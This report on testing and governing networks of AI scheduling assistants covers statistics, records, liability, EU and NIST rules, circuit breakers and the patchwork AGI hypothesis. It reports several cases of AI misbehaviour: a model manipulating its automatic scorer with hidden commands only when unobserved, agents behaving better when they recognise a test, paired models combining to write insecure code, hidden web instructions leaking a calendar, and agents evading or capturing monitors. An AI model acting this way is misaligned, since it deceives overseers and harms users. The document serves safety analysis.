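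To measure recovery, the tester can give Cara's assistant a false calendar and record when somebody notices, when the error stops spreading, and when the friends have a correct booking and their money back. Undoing the assistant's bookings could take days, even though repairing the assistant itself may take minutes.

### What ten runs can show

Suppose the assistants succeed in nine runs out of ten. Their true success rate could still be anywhere from about 55% to over 99%. These are the limits of the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. More runs narrow it slowly:

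| Result | True success rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55% to over 99% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Comparing two systems takes even more runs. To reliably distinguish a true rate of 90% from one of 80%, a tester needs about 200 runs of each system.

Ruling out rare failures is harder still. If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. With a million meetings a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures.

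This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent. If a tester repeats each of 30 scenarios ten times, and the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the 300 runs contain about as much information as:

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent runs

Without a failure, these rule out only failure rates above about 5%. New scenarios are therefore worth more than repeats.

Long tasks also need very reliable steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time. Catching and fixing half of the errors along the way raises the overall rate from 82% to 90%.

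Thousands of runs require automatic scoring, which agents can sometimes cheat. Hammond and colleagues describe a small model that wrote film reviews for another model to score from 0 to 10. The small model's training texts had mentioned that hidden commands can manipulate such scorers. In about 4% of cases, it used such a command to get a score of 1,000, but it never tried this when told that people would score the reviews. Where possible, ordinary software should do the scoring, for example by checking whether all eight calendars show the same booking.

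### Testing assistants together

Assistants that pass every test alone can still fail when they interact. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5. One was trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance and learned to move right, while the other was trained on Indian rules and learned to move left. When they shared a simulated road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, while two copies without this training did so in only two. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but more capable models that had learned conflicting rules would block the ambulance too.

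Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If six companies make assistants, there are 1,287 possible mixes for a group of eight, and testing each mix 300 times would take more than 386,000 runs. Every update would require more. A tester can instead test all 21 pairings, including each assistant with a copy of itself, and add a random sample of larger groups. The companies also have to let others test their unreleased assistants. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder this, and suggest that governments help arrange joint tests.

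Their report is also a useful checklist. It lists three ways for groups of agents to fail and seven factors that make failure more likely. Here is how a tester might check for each one:

| Risk | A test with the friends' assistants |
|---|---|
| Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Give everyone the same favourite time and see whether they book it |
| Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Make rooms scarce and see whether threats or stalling pay off |
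| Collusion: agents cooperate where they should compete | Compare rents when landlords' assistants can and can't talk |
| Information asymmetries | Tell only one assistant that the room may close |
| Network effects | Change who can write to whom |
| Selection pressures | Let users switch to whichever assistant earns most, and see whether more aggressive ones take over |
| Destabilising dynamics | Run thousands of rounds and look for growing swings |
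| Commitment and trust | Have one assistant break a promise and see who still deals with it |
| Emergent agency: the group has goals or abilities that no member has | Compare the group with the best single agent |
| Multi-agent security | Have several attackers each make a harmless-looking request |

### From simulation to an open network

A builder can test a network in simulation, then in a closed pilot with real users, and then by opening it gradually. Each stage misses something:

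| Stage | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Mistakes in the rules and responses to attacks too dangerous to try on real people | Requests nobody thought of, and agents that behave better because they recognise a test |
| Closed pilot | Users who misunderstand their assistant or approve everything | Strangers, determined attackers and rare faults |
| Gradual opening | Rare faults and real attacks | Problems that appear only when most people have joined |

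Suppose a fault ruins one meeting in 1,000. If 50 groups each hold a weekly meeting during an eight-week pilot, the fault has only a 33% chance of occurring at least once in their 400 meetings. Opening the network to 1% of a million weekly meetings would let the builder find the fault quickly, but the fault would ruin about ten meetings a week.

Gradual opening can also give false reassurance. In the earlier example of a spreading fault, each affected assistant had five contacts and affected 1.5 more on average. If only a tenth of people have joined and they are scattered at random, each assistant has half a contact on average, and an affected one affects only 0.15 more. The same fault would die out if it appeared before about two thirds of people had joined.

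This is another reason to open a network to one whole town or several complete clubs first. The town would bear more of the risk, so the builder should initially limit contact between the town's assistants and outsiders.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with narrow uses in a controlled market. Every channel to the outside world, such as payments or email, would have a gate, and people would check important actions. The paper acknowledges that the market is valuable only if it can affect the real world, but each channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. There may also be too many actions for people to check.

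Before each expansion, the builder should write down which results would stop it. A builder who expects ten ruined meetings in 10,000 could set the limit at 20. If the true rate were ten, 20 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 200. Without a limit set in advance, the builder can easily explain away bad results once customers are waiting.

### Records of what the assistants did

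Suppose Ana's assistant has a message confirming that Ben will come, but Ben's assistant has no record of sending it. If the message carries a valid signature from Ben's assistant, then Ben's assistant sent it. The signed records that Chugh and colleagues propose should also reveal any later changes.

One way to do this is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text, and changing even one letter changes the hash. Each entry in the record includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate all the later ones. Ana's assistant could still rewrite its whole record, so it should send its latest hash to Ben's with every message. It should also ask for signed receipts, because without them a record can't show whether a missing reply was never sent or never arrived.

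A signed record proves what an assistant sent but not why. To find the cause of a mistake, an investigator also needs the assistant's instructions, its use of tools and the information it had at the time. Tomašev and colleagues recommend recording all of these in a standard form. Because these records contain much more private data than the messages, a reasonable compromise is for the user's provider to keep them, give an independent body only their hashes, and release the contents after a complaint. The investigator can then use the hashes to check that nobody has changed the records.

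Records are much less useful if assistants log in as their users. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, notes that an agent's actions then look the same as the person's in every log. *Back to the Future*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving agents their own identities, linked to the people they act for. It also warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. A log that shows Ana approving 40 requests in a minute is therefore weak evidence that she agreed to the one that cost her $240.

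Each conversation may look harmless on its own, even in a complete record, as when the students' agents pooled their answers about the professor's week. An investigator therefore needs the records of all the conversations involved, and a legal or contractual right to get them.

### Who pays when two assistants cause a loss

Suppose Ben's assistant gives the wrong date, Ana's fails to detect that this contradicts an earlier message, and Ana pays $240 for a room that nobody uses. She probably still owes the landlord. Under a law that nearly every US state has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. It is uncertain whether Ana can recover the money from Ben or from the companies behind the assistants.

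Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable. When they wrote in February 2025, courts had said little about what people should expect from AI agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot misinformed him about a fare, but that case involved a company's own chatbot on its own website. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's Comet interpreted anti-hacking laws and did not decide who is liable for an assistant's mistakes.

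Test results could change who is liable. A company that has measured a 1% rate of wrong dates can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen one. This gives companies a reason to test less. Lawmakers could counter it by requiring tests or by treating a failure to test as negligence.

If a court finds both companies responsible, it can apply an existing rule called joint and several liability, which would let Ana collect the full $240 from either company. If Ana's provider paid her and the court assigned three quarters of the blame to Ben's provider, Ana's provider could claim $180 from Ben's. The rule protects Ana if one company is bankrupt or abroad, but a company may have to pay for a stranger's mistake. Providers will therefore want to know whose assistants they are dealing with, which could push an open network back towards a list of approved members.

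Tomašev and colleagues suggest company law as a model, because a company answers for harm that its employees cause together. The model works well for a lasting business made up of agents, with an owner and a bank account, but poorly for eight assistants that cooperate for 20 minutes and then disband, unless the law names somebody in advance to answer for them.

Insurance is more practical for small losses. If one booking in 1,000 loses $240, covering those losses costs 24 cents per booking before the insurer's expenses. Tomašev and colleagues propose that insurers charge more to cover riskier agents and refuse to cover those with inadequate controls. But assistants that share a model can all fail at once. One bad update that ruins 3,000 bookings in a day would cost $720,000, so an insurer needs reserves for such days and a limit on how many copies of one assistant it covers.

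### Laws and official standards in 2026

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring in a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A victim has to show that a defect caused the damage but doesn't have to prove carelessness. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim from any of them. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the destruction of private data, but not purely financial losses such as Ana's. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so someone harmed by a tool like OpenClaw may have no claim against its developers.

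The EU's AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before and after they release AI, rather than who compensates victims. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but dropped them in 2025. The Act's extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models apply to each model individually, so a network of weaker models could become dangerous without those duties applying to any of them.

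US work on agents consists mainly of voluntary guidance. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme, begun on 17 February 2026, that supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked companies and researchers how to identify agents and control what they may do. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the proposed project would examine how to trace an action to an agent and then to the person who gave it permission.

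This work suits companies' own agents better than Ana's. In *Back to the Future*, NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder, because the business receiving a request has little or no control over the agent's identity and may be unable to tell the agent from a person. NIST's vocabulary for attacks on agents is also still a draft, announced in November and open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

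Guidance on incidents is more specific. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. Its ten practices include keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and checking that containment works before agents resume. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The document defines a "control incident" as covering only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so it would exclude a case where hidden instructions on a web page made Cara's assistant leak Ben's calendar.

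### Who can suspend an assistant or a network

Several parties can stop part of an open network, but none of them can stop all of it:

| Who | What they can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her own assistant | Work it has already handed to other agents |
| The company hosting her assistant | Every assistant it hosts | Other companies' assistants and those on users' own computers |
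| The issuer of assistants' identity credentials | Dealings with anyone who requires those credentials | Dealings with anyone who doesn't |
| A bank or card network | Payments through it | Messages, data leaks and other forms of payment |
| A court or regulator | Companies within its reach | Companies abroad and copies of free software |

Chugh and colleagues propose letting institutions revoke an agent's identity, after which other agents' software would refuse its messages. This doesn't require access to the faulty assistant's computer, but it works only if the other companies enforce the decision. They should therefore agree beforehand on who may order a suspension, how long it can last without a review and how the owner can appeal.

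For problems that affect many agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Automatic monitors would first slow down particular agents or make their transactions more expensive. In an emergency, they could pause everything except essential activity. Cancellations and refunds should count as essential, or the pause could trap people's money. Like a cancellation, a pause has to reach every agent that received work from another agent.

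Starting with mild measures makes sense because real emergencies are rare. If one occurs on one day in 1,000, and the monitor always detects it but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, there will be about ten false alarms for every real one. Slowing a few agents that often is tolerable, but closing the whole network probably isn't.

Tomašev and colleagues would also keep the exact triggers secret, since agents might otherwise stay just below them. Secrecy makes it harder for an honest company to challenge a suspension, so at least an outside reviewer should know the triggers. Independent overseers also guard against what Tomašev and colleagues call capture, in which a powerful company or even the agents themselves gain control of the system meant to restrain them.

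### A network more capable than its members

*Distributional AGI Safety* is mainly about a larger danger, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a network of agents that each fall short of it. AGI is an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues call their idea the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". To write a financial report, for example, one agent could ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release.

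They expect such networks to grow because specialised agents are often cheaper than the best general model, and protocols such as A2A and MCP make them easy to combine. A better way of assigning tasks could then suddenly make the whole network more capable, perhaps without anyone noticing. They suggest looking for groups that regularly solve tasks in many fields that none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

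There is some evidence that combining models can add abilities. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues that paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that accepted them. Alone, each model produced code with deliberate security holes in less than 3% of attempts. Together they succeeded in 43%, because the capable model did the difficult parts that looked harmless and the weaker one did the rest. This is a good reason to test models in combination, but the ability the pair gained is far from general intelligence.

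Hammond and colleagues call discussion of such emergent abilities and goals "necessarily quite speculative". In early 2025 they knew of no case in which a group of advanced agents had formed a collective agent. The later intrusion at Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents makes it harder to dismiss the possibility of large groups of agents acting together. But many similar agents attacking one target are different from a group of specialists that together can do almost anything.

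The scheduling experiments also count against the hypothesis, at least for now. A single agent with all the calendars could do a job that groups of agents often failed at, so connecting agents can make them less capable. Single agents have also improved since Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As a single agent gets better at a wider range of tasks, it has less need for other agents, although specialists may still be cheaper.

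A test can also be too easy to pass, since almost any company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues accept that including people could make their idea trivial, and would count a network that includes them only if the agents set the goals and gave the people narrow jobs. A fair test would compare the network with the best single agent, giving both the same tools, information and computing power. Otherwise a group of eight agents might win only because it had eight times the computing power.

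An open network would make that test difficult, because no single company sees all the agents' work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which builds on the patchwork hypothesis, proposes institutions to govern economies of agents. It acknowledges that its design monitors individual agents and pairs but can't detect a larger group that is becoming more capable. It also notes that safety checks can make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, so a market may favour the least trustworthy agents.
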